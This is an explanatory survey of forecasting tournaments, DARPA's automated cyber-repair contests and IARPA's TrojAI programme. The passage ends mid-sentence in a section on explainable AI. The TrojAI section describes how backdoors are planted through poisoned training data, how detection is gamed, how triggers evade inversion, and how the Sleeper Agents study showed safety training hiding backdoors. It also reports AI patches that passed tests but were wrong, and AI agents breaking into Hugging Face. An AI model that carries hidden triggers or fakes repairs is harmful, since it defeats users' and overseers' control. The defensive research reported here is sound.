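This method may be worst at scoring forecasts of the events that governments most want to foresee. Suppose each of 100 possible disasters has an independent 1% chance of happening this year. One forecaster says 1% for each, and another says 0.1%. The second has understated the danger tenfold, but her expected score on the tournament's scale is worse by only 0.00016 per question. If none of the disasters happens, which has a 37% chance, she gets the better score.

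A surprise can also make good methods look bad. In September 2011, one question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which counted. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One question is weak evidence about a method, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, but a rare disaster may provide only one case to judge by.

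In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Distant events are also difficult to forecast because people who must wait that long for a score learn very slowly.

According to AI Impacts, Tetlock's reply is to replace a large, vague question with several small, precise ones that bear on it. A forecaster worried about a war in ten years might answer questions about this year's troop movements and trade restrictions. This is an improvement because answers to the small questions can be scored, but someone still has to judge how much they reveal about the large one, and that judgment isn't scored.

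A study of about a million resolved questions partly supports both sides. Crowds were generally well calibrated over periods from hours to years but showed systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

### AI forecasters

The tournaments gave AI researchers a way to score forecasts and a human standard to beat. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about the future. It is an unusually secure held-out test because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are submitted. In ForecastBench's first comparison, in 2024, expert humans clearly beat the best language model.

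The gap then closed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that by October 2025 the best model trailed superforecasters by 0.017 on the single-gap Brier scale, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models, which is similar to what the Good Judgment Project did with people.

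Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute has to adjust statistically for the difference between old and new questions, and accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) points out that some of the questions come from prediction markets and that forecasters are given the market's current price. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or machine, reliably beat that price, so a program could have done well by copying it.

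The website Metaculus avoids the first problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions given to bots in the spring 2026 round. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the newest comparison. A negative score means the team of leading bots did worse than the professionals.

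| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals individually still beat every bot. Selection also matters for bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

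By late 2026 the best AI systems were therefore about as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary questions of the kind IARPA had once paid thousands of volunteers to answer. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), noting that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. He works with a company that makes one of those bots.

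*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. IARPA had asked for conditional forecasts in 2010, and they are the "contingent" part of ACE's name. They are especially useful for choosing between policies, but hard to score, because a forecast of what would follow from a decision can be checked only if someone makes that decision.

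## DARPA contests in automated software security

DARPA has held two contests for cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. A security flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider crash a program, read its data or take control of it. According to DARPA (2016), analysts estimated that such flaws lasted ten months on average before anyone found and repaired them. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, the systems worked on custom-made programs, most of them small. In the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, they worked on real open-source software and could consult language models.

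### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Fuzzing means running a program on a very large number of varied inputs and watching for crashes. A good fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program and alters it to make further inputs. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like the $x$ in an equation. It follows the program step by step, collects the conditions an input must meet to reach a given point, and solves them to find such an input.

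Suppose a program reads a 32-bit whole number $x$ and runs a faulty piece of code only if $3x + 7 = 3{,}007$. Fuzzing with random inputs has one chance in about 4.3 billion of reaching the fault on each try, while symbolic execution can solve the equation to get $x = 1{,}000$. But a program with 30 independent yes-or-no tests has more than a billion possible paths, far too many for symbolic execution to work out one by one. Fuzzing copes better with such a program because it only has to run the program on each input.

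David Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University had specialised in symbolic execution before it entered the Cyber Grand Challenge. Brumley (2018) writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that the group learned from the contest to stop looking for a single best technique. The group's system, Mayhem, found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution, though symbolic execution had often reached the promising part of the program first.

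Shellphish, a team based at the University of California at Santa Barbara, combined the two techniques in much the same way. Its members Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues describe the work in *Mechanical Phish* (2018). Both techniques were older than the contest, so it steered entrants towards combining existing methods rather than developing new ones. Shellphish says the contest also made its free analysis software, angr, much more reliable, and that other laboratories and companies have since built on the software.

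### Why doing nothing would have come third

More than 100 teams registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Their systems competed for about nine hours, over 96 rounds, with no outside connection. Each had to protect its own copies of a set of programs and prove flaws in its rivals' copies.

DARPA wrote a simple operating system for the contest. It offered programs just seven basic services, while Linux offers more than 300. Teams using symbolic execution had to describe every service to their analysis software, so having fewer services made the technique much easier to use. Almost every entrant used it.

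For each program in each round, the score was

$$100 \times \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival could attack the program and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as a team proved the flaw against more of its rivals. A perfect entry earned 400 points, and a program that its owner left alone and nobody attacked earned 200.

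*The only winning move* (2016) uses DARPA's published data to work out what a system that did nothing at all would have scored.

| System | Total score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem (first prize, 2 million dollars) | 270,042 |
| Xandra (second) | 262,036 |
| Doing nothing (hypothetical) | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish, from Shellphish (third) | 254,452 |
| Lowest of the seven | 236,248 |

Doing nothing would have scored well because working attacks were rare. Counting each program in each round separately, some team had a working attack in only 259 of 1,422 cases, or 18%. In the rest, an untouched program got full marks for security. A team that installed a patch lost defence points for a round and risked slowing the program. The estimated score for doing nothing is somewhat generous, since an attack that failed against patched rivals might have worked on an unpatched system. Shellphish's own estimate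 is lower, at 255,678, but would still have taken third place.

Shellphish had decided to install every patch as soon as it was ready. It calculates that it would have won, with 271,506 points, if it had installed each patch only once it could exploit the flaw being patched. Mayhem won even though it broke down partway through and did little afterwards.

*The only winning move* defends the rules by arguing that only a team with both a proof and a patch could score consistently well. But a score that ranks an idle machine third is a poor measure of repair. Plain accuracy has the same flaw, since it gives a high score to a smoke detector that never goes off.

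Mayhem later played in a hacking tournament against 14 human teams. It finished last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, though it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's contest, had said that any finish other than last would be shocking.

### Real code and a six-day final

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. Forty-two teams entered. The top seven in the August 2024 semifinal each won $2 million and a place in the final, which offered another $8.5 million in prizes.

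Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the final. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on 53 challenge projects. The organisers scored 48 of these, which they had made from 24 open-source projects. The open-source projects included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

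The organisers had planted 63 flaws. They based most of them on old flaws but wrote them afresh, so that the answers could not be in any language model's training data. Challenges that covered a whole project lasted 12 hours, and those that covered a recent change to the code lasted six. The systems also had to judge 13 warnings, five of them false, of the kind that automatic code checkers produce.

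### A worked score

A proof was an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, and it was worth up to 2 points. A patch was worth up to 6 and a correct verdict on a warning up to 1. With time $t$ remaining out of a total $T$, a team received the fraction

$$\tau = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2T}$$

of the full value, so an answer at the deadline earned half. A team could also state which proof and patch belonged to the same flaw. A correct link earned half of their combined points, and a wrong one lost the same amount. (Links to warnings carried extra points.) Finally, the organisers multiplied the total for each challenge by

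$$M = 1 - (1-r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate.

Take an invented six-hour challenge. A system proves a flaw after an hour and a half, which earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. After three hours it submits a working patch, worth 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, and correctly links the two for another 3.125. The total is 9.375 points for three accurate submissions. Wrong submissions reduce it as follows:

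| Wrong submissions | Accuracy | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 9.38 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.996 | 9.34 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.938 | 8.79 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.760 | 7.12 |

The first mistake lowers the score by 0.04 points, and a fourth would lower it by about eleven times as much. Since a patch for another flaw might earn 4.5 points, a team with a clean record should submit one even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. The formula roughly achieves the organisers' aims of allowing experiments and discouraging floods of bad reports. The penalty for carelessly linking a patch to the wrong flaw was much larger, and would have cut the score of the system in the example from 9.4 to 3.1.

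### Methods the rules favoured

Every scored project came with entry points for fuzzing, which are small programs that feed inputs into one part of a larger program. The organisers took this setup from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and did not score five projects for which they had supplied no entry points. Because teams also had to prove a flaw by making the program misbehave, fuzzing was the obvious first method. All seven teams ran many fuzzers in parallel, and two relied on fuzzing alone for their proofs.

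The contest also favoured language models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were partners. Months before the final, DARPA (2025) described the entries as "incorporating cutting-edge large language models", and all seven teams used them. Having credit for commercial models probably mattered more than the amount, since five teams spent under a quarter of theirs. Because the credit made these models free to use, teams had little reason to develop open ones. Two teams adapted open models to the task, and only one of them used its adapted model in the final.

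A rule change between the semifinal and the final clearly affected the teams' methods. In the semifinal, a team could patch only flaws it had proved itself, which put systems that were better at repair than discovery at a disadvantage. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from every team. Three teams then built systems that could patch a suspected flaw without proof. To limit the penalties for bad guesses, all three held these patches back for part of the challenge.

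DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The teams surely improved, but so did the language models, and the organisers had replaced a tightly restricted computing environment with a generous budget.

DARPA's distinctive contribution was probably to make teams combine language models with fuzzers and test the repairs, in systems that had to run for days without anyone to restart them. It is hard to credit DARPA with the wider turn to language models in security research, because programmers were already using them when the contest began, and Anthropic has since announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos, that finds serious flaws.

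### Three designs

The top three teams relied on language models to different degrees. Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, ran many independent methods side by side so that each could succeed where others failed. To write each patch, its system ran eight different agents (language models that use software tools and choose their own next steps) and stopped when one succeeded.

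Trail of Bits, a New York security company, divided the work into fixed steps that its engineers understood well, and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. It avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones could handle a well-divided problem. Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, gave its agents the most freedom. The agents listed suspected flaws, and the rest of the system tried to prove, patch or dismiss each one.

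| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for proofs | 79.6 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| Points for patches | 171.0 | 100.9 | 101.6 |
| Accurate patches | 84% | 79% | 32% |
| Points lost to inaccuracy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.3 |
| Spending on computing and models (thousand dollars) | 103 | 40 | 32 |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Prize (million dollars) | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |

Theori led Trail of Bits by 227 points to 220 before the accuracy penalty, but it lost second place and 1.5 million dollars because of its wrong submissions.

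### What decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the results. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven, while Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase and Theori's showed none after the fourth. The last-placed system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

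To see how hard the flaws were, the researchers ran some basic tools on them in the laboratory. An ordinary parallel fuzzer found 34 of the 63, including three-quarters of those in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java code. Two simple patching agents, which were given a proof of each flaw, repaired 31 and 33. The researchers think a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have ranked in the top three. As in 2016, much of the difficulty was in keeping the systems running.

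The finalists proved 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. The researchers give most of the credit to language models, which could read the code and work out what a valid input looked like. The best evidence comes from a team called FuzzingBrain, which added only language models to plain parallel fuzzing and still proved several flaws that fuzzing alone had not.

The final score is a poor measure of which design was best, because a team may have lost points to a crashed server rather than a weak method. The Java results are a fairer comparison, since the organisers released nearly all of the Java challenges while most systems were still running. Theori earned the most points for proofs on these challenges, and Team Atlanta earned the most for patches even though its system failed on one group of them. Giving agents more freedom may therefore have helped with discovery, but the evidence comes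 from only one contest.

The study has its own weaknesses. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest, were among its co-authors. They had excellent access to the records but also an interest in the results. The basic fuzzer and one of the two patching agents came from Team Atlanta's own software, so the finding that basic techniques would have done well partly reflects the performance of the winner's components. The basic tools also worked on one flaw at a time, with three attempts each, whereas the contest systems had to share their computers among dozens of tasks. The teams had uploaded only some of their logs, so the researchers usually could not tell which technique had solved a given flaw.

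### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

In the laboratory experiment, two people also read every patch that had passed the automatic checks. Those checks confirmed that the program still compiled, the proof no longer worked and the functional tests passed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced 53 such patches, of which 20 (38%) were wrong. The other agent produced 57, of which 26 (46%) were wrong.

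Some of these patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place. For example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions in an endless loop without correcting the error that kept it going. Other patches damaged something the tests did not cover. One patch to an image library gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges, and another removed a security flaw but made the program waste memory.

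Both agents used a language model from February 2025, so current models may make fewer mistakes of this kind. However, Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation reports that researchers later reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

The contest's scoring was automatic too, so some of the patches that earned points were probably wrong. Zhang and colleagues believe that most finalists made such errors less often than the laboratory agents, and cite the teams' accuracy scores. This comparison seems weak because the accuracy scores reflect patches that failed the organisers' tests, while the laboratory figures cover bad patches that passed testing.

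### What the rules protected

The harms at stake were break-ins through unrepaired flaws, services that stopped working because of bad repairs, and volunteers' time wasted on false reports. Both contests addressed bad repairs in their scoring. In 2016 a patch that disabled a program reduced the score for that program to zero, because the availability score multiplied all the others. One of the best teams at finding flaws missed the final because its patches performed poorly. In 2025 a patch that failed the functional tests earned no points, but it did not count as inaccurate because the organisers reasoned that a real project's own tests would catch it.

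The 2025 rules also required some robustness against attackers, since a patch had to withstand every proof of the flaw that any team had found. The 2016 contest had gone further by letting rivals study each patch and look for a way round it. But direct competition rewarded behaviour that would be unwelcome in real software. Shellphish, for example, hid a back door in its patches so that it could attack any rival that copied them. The AI Cyber Challenge removed the incentive for such tricks by having the teams work separately.

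Neither contest scored interpretability. The AI Cyber Challenge's organizers valued a correct link between proof and patch because it would save a developer time, but a program scored the submissions, so a clear explanation earned no points. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams later had to change their systems to produce reports that people could easily read.

Each system ran on an isolated network where it could reach only the contest server, the language models and the software it needed to build the projects. That precaution has looked more important since July 2026, when AI agents in another security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

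### After the contest

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems. Four did so on the day of the results, and DARPA says all seven are now open source. Attackers can also use them. Zhang and colleagues respond that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, which helps defenders who install the repairs promptly, though an attacker can use them to find flaws and skip the repairs.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, while Zhang and colleagues count 25. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that independent engineers reproduced 27, but that some did not matter for security. For example, the developers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, warn users that any file may cause errors, so they do not treat such errors as flaws. Woeste suggests that future systems should check a project's own definition of a security problem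 before reporting one.

DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, when the paid work ended in March 2026. DARPA paid out $830,000, which is $10,000 per flaw, although Cybersecurity Dive describes $10,000 as the limit for each project.

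Some teams continued their work without the prizes, which is better evidence of lasting influence. FuzzingBrain has reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 and repaired 36. Many of the published systems depended on the contest's computers, so Team Atlanta's laboratory built a framework, OSS-CRS, that lets people run them elsewhere and combine several.

Cost may limit who uses these tools. DARPA put the average at about $152 per task, but the spending listed by Zhang and colleagues works out to about $960 per project for each team, so DARPA seems to have counted tasks smaller than a project. Former competitors say their tools are still far cheaper to run than the big AI companies' products, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

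DARPA most wanted to help the operators of critical infrastructure, but they have been slow to respond. Theori has signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some believe their own security staff are sufficient, and others are interested but can't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, in a project with the Department of Health and Human Services, but it had to build an entirely new system. The contest had supplied readable source code, but medical device software usually comes only as binary machine code, which is much harder for language models to analyse.

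## Contests to detect backdoors and to explain AI decisions

DARPA's cyber reasoning systems looked for flaws in code that people had written. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read through them for mistakes. Someone who tampers with the training can hide an instruction in the weights. IARPA's programme Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) paid teams to detect this kind of sabotage. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which overlapped with it, paid teams to build systems that could explain their decisions to people. Both programmes made a safety property the task, whereas earlier contests had treated safety as at most a side condition.

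### What TrojAI tested

A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their uniforms but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. An attacker could plant this backdoor by adding pictures of soldiers with the patch, labelled "civilian", to the training data. The network would still pass ordinary tests, because the patch would rarely appear in them. The harm is a loss of control, since an outsider can decide when the system fails.

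IARPA assumed that the buyer receives a finished network and knows little about how it was trained, as often happens when organisations download one from the internet. It invited proposals in 2019 and started the programme in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. The main contractors were Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, most of which worked with university groups.

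NIST and its partners built the test material. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 trained networks, about half of them with backdoors, in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The smallest networks classified PDF files as malicious or harmless, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. Triggers included polygons on street signs, Instagram-style photo filters, and words or phrases in a text.

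Each round had a public set of networks for training detectors and a sealed set for testing them. As in its face recognition tests, NIST ran the teams' software on its own machines. IARPA wanted an automatic tool, and teams with access to the test networks might have found some triggers by hand. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, and a public leaderboard showed the results. They received 1,000 training networks in the first round, but in some later rounds they received only one clean network and one with a backdoor, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

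### How the score treated confidence

For each network, a detector stated the probability $p$ that it contained a backdoor. The first official score was cross-entropy, which averages a penalty over all $N$ networks:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if network $i$ has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A detector that gives every network a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69. To pass an early round, a team had to score half that or lower, about 0.345.

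Take an invented test of ten networks, five of them with backdoors. A detector judges nine correctly but mistakes one clean network for a sabotaged one. Its score depends heavily on how sure it claims to be:

| Confidence in every verdict | Correct verdicts | Cross-entropy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9 of 10 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 9 of 10 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
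| 50% (no verdict) | – | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Cross-entropy rewards honest probabilities, as the Brier score did in IARPA's forecasting tournaments, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. At 99.9% confidence, one mistake cancels the benefit of nine correct verdicts. A team with that record would succeed in a round if it capped its confidence at 90%, without finding any more backdoors. TrojAI's teams soon learned to cap their probabilities, and spent a lot of time on such adjustments. In one round in 2020, an Indiana University detector that was moderately good at telling backdoored networks from clean ones had a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times as bad as guessing.

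IARPA therefore changed its main score to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector assigns a higher probability of a backdoor to a randomly chosen backdoored network than to a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The new score depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their exact values, so teams could concentrate on detection.

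The change also made the contest less useful to a buyer with one suspicious network, who needs to know how likely it is to be sabotaged. A good ranking of many networks does not provide that. The even split between clean and backdoored networks also made the task look more practical than it was. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean networks. In the contest, 90% of its verdicts would be right. Among 1,000 downloaded networks, ten of them backdoored, it would flag nine backdoored networks and 99 clean ones.

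### Weight analysis

The fastest detectors searched a network's weights for patterns that backdoors tend to leave, without running the network. One group at the University of California at San Diego, for example, added up the weights leading to each possible answer in a network's final layer. A backdoor has to push all kinds of input towards one answer, so that answer's total is often unusually large.

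Most weight-analysis teams instead computed many statistics for each training network, such as the average, spread and largest values in each layer, and used them to train an ordinary classifier to separate clean networks from sabotaged ones. The International Computer Science Institute's version checked all the networks in one malware round in about ten minutes and scored 0.99.

Networks are hard to compare by their weights because two networks can do exactly the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so weights in the same position may do different things. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helps. Sorting raised one detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit-reading networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate, privately organised contest held in 2022 while TrojAI was still running.

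### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion means searching for the trigger itself. For a network that reads street signs, the search goes roughly like this:

1. Put a random patch on some ordinary pictures of stop signs.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would move the network towards one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit".
3. Change the patch accordingly, and repeat many times.
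4. If a small patch now produces that wrong answer on nearly every picture, treat the network as suspect.

The search can be very slow because the attacker's chosen answer is unknown. Purdue University's team concentrated on the answers whose patches were shrinking fastest, which cut the time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. The search was harder still for networks that locate several objects in one picture. Existing tools needed about 50 hours per network, but NIST allowed ten minutes. The team's new method took a few hundred seconds.

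Words posed a different problem, because a program can make a pixel slightly redder but can't make "cat" slightly more like "dog". The Purdue group's program instead used mixtures of all the words in the vocabulary, which it could adjust gradually to find which words came to dominate.

### Why inversion did better on larger networks

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as networks grew. Their tables allow only a few direct comparisons:

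| Round | Average size of a network | Weight analysis (ROC-AUC) | Trigger inversion (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.15 GB | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Street signs, September 2022 | 0.15 GB | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.30 GB | 0.75 | 0.93 |

This pattern makes sense because a large network can spread a backdoor over many weights, changing each so little that the change is lost among normal variations. A larger network also has more weights to measure, so a classifier needs more example networks to learn which measurements matter, but NIST was supplying fewer. Trigger inversion looks for the misbehaviour directly, so it depends less on a library of examples.

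Those rounds also differed in ways other than size. The August 2022 networks came in two designs and used one dataset, which suited a classifier trained on examples, while the February 2023 networks were more varied. Weight analysis did much worse in the February round even though NIST had made those networks by adjusting public ones, which should have helped because a detector can compare such a network with the original.

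### Perfect scores on language models, then failure

In the language model round of April 2024, four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. Purdue's program, BAIT, searched for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It tried each item in the model's vocabulary as a first word and checked what the model was most likely to write next. A model trained to produce one fixed sentence tends to continue it with unusually high probability once given the first word.

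The test contained only 12 models. A perfect score is still unlikely to be luck, but 12 models can't represent many kinds of attack. NIST had also included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers tried the four detectors with perfect scores on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and in the worst case were close to guessing. An attacker might be content with an unreliable backdoor if thousands of people use the model every day.

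The next language model round, in October 2024, had 136 test models, and no detector reached 0.6. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make the traditional methods obsolete. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an idea, such as "computer science", with no fixed wording. This is a sweeping conclusion to draw from only two language model rounds, but the second round's result supports it more strongly than the first round's contradicts it.

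The backdoors left traces inside the models. In a separate experiment on models built for the April round, researchers recorded a model's internal activity on texts with and without the trigger, then drew a simple dividing line between the two. This typically gave a ROC-AUC of 0.99, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. But the researchers had to know the trigger to collect the examples, and someone buying a model would not know it.

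### Did the detectors learn how NIST makes backdoors?

A detector could score well by recognising NIST's way of building sabotaged networks and still miss networks sabotaged by others. NIST's staff looked for signs of this by testing image detectors from each of three rounds on networks from the other two. Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team, Perspecta with Purdue and Rutgers, got better over time at building detectors that worked across rounds, and some of its entries for the third of these rounds also did well on the first.

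The staff also compared each detector's results on the public networks, the sealed test networks and a second sealed set. Several early entries did very well on the public networks but poorly on both sealed sets, so they had largely memorised their examples. Scores on the two sealed sets were similar, so repeated submissions had not revealed much about the test. Sealing the networks could not correct for characteristics that all of NIST's networks shared.

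Other evidence suggests that detectors depended on such habits. Their accuracy varied with how long NIST had trained a network and how fast it had adjusted the weights, neither of which makes a network more or less dangerous. In the street sign round of September 2022, accuracy on backdoored networks fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a photo filter. Some of the programme's researchers also showed that an attacker who knows about trigger inversion can design a backdoor to evade it.

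Some detectors still worked when conditions changed. SRI's detector for game-playing programs scored 0.99 in one simulated world and, without adjustment, 0.98 in a modified one. The scores of detectors for question-answering networks typically fell by less than 0.05 when the backdoors worked less often. However, Reese and colleagues found that methods transferred poorly between different kinds of AI. A team moving from images to language could often keep its general idea but had to redo much of the work.

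The detectors seem to have learned something real about backdoors, but also a good deal about how NIST produced the models. NIST's *Results* warns leaderboard readers that a score applies only to the dataset used to compute it and does not measure a detector's general quality.

### "Natural" Trojans

A network can learn something like a backdoor without an attacker. If nearly every cow in its training pictures stands on grass, the network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and anyone who notices can exploit that. TrojAI's researchers called such accidental weaknesses natural Trojans. These weaknesses complicate the scoring, because a detector that finds one in a clean network has found a real weakness but gets a worse score.

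Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory examined clean networks that at least half the teams had wrongly flagged. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks. They had often received stronger adversarial training, which shows a network misleading inputs so that it learns to resist them. NIST had used this training partly to make the contest fairer, by reducing accidental weaknesses that detectors might confuse with backdoors, but in some rounds it may have made clean networks look more suspicious.

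The laboratory then attacked the street sign networks with patches it had designed itself. Large patches could fool both clean and backdoored networks. Small ones, about the size of NIST's triggers, were usually much less reliable than a planted trigger, which worked almost every time. The main exceptions were patches that had reproduced the planted trigger. When the chosen sign had a planted trigger, 73% of the most successful small patches on backdoored networks produced the wrong answer that the trigger was meant to cause.

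The laboratory concluded that natural weaknesses had probably not distorted the scores, but the final report's chapter on lessons learned says these weaknesses often led to false alarms. Both conclusions could be partly right, because the patch experiment covered only one round and one kind of trigger. The disagreement matters because a buyer may want to reject a network with a serious weakness even if nobody planted it.

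### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a sabotaged network is expensive, so the later rounds asked teams to repair one. The score, called fidelity, multiplied the share of the attack that a repair removed by the share of normal ability that it kept:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{attack success before} - \text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

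If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 20% and the network's accuracy from 90% to 81%, it removes 75% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. For clean networks, only the accuracy factor counted.

SRI's best method scored at least 0.94 on street signs. It compared a network's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and corrected anything unusual. SRI had trained the method on networks with similar, known backdoors.

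Results for language models were much worse. In late 2024, the best of the seven entries on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and attacks on its repaired models still succeeded 66% of the time on average. Another entry cut attack success to about 41%, but its models scored only 25% on a general knowledge test with four choices per question, the same as guessing.

The published averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean. An entry that returned every model untouched would therefore have scored 1 on nine models and 0 on twelve, for an average of 0.43, which would have beaten three of the seven entries. Doing nothing had also scored well in the Cyber Grand Challenge, because that contest too penalised damage to things that didn't need repair.

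Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved scientific problem. Even after a successful repair, a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. The team cites *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which backdoors in language models survived standard safety training. Training the models on inputs that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

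### Who took part

IARPA opened its leaderboard to everyone and published the networks to draw in the wider research community, but according to the final report, it attracted less outside participation than it had hoped. Entering took a lot of work, which outside teams had to do without a contract. Each team had to package its research code to run unattended on NIST's computers, and debugging a failed submission could be slow.

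The data probably reached more researchers than the contest did. Reese and colleagues say researchers around the world used the published networks, and call the datasets a standard in AI safety research, though this is the programme's view of its own work. TrojAI's main methods came from earlier research, such as Neural Cleanse, a well-known form of trigger inversion published before the contracts began. The programme made such methods faster, extended them to text, games and malware, and showed where they failed.

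### Explanations judged by people

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme tested explanations on people because there were no correct answers to score them against. DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The agency wanted AI systems that stayed accurate while letting their users understand them, trust them to the right degree and manage them. Eleven teams built such systems. A group at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory helped to evaluate the results.

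The teams worked in two areas, the analysis of data such as images and video, and the supervision of autonomous machines. Within these they chose their own problems, so DARPA could not rank them on one leaderboard. In a typical study, some people used an AI system with explanations and others used it without. The main measures were:
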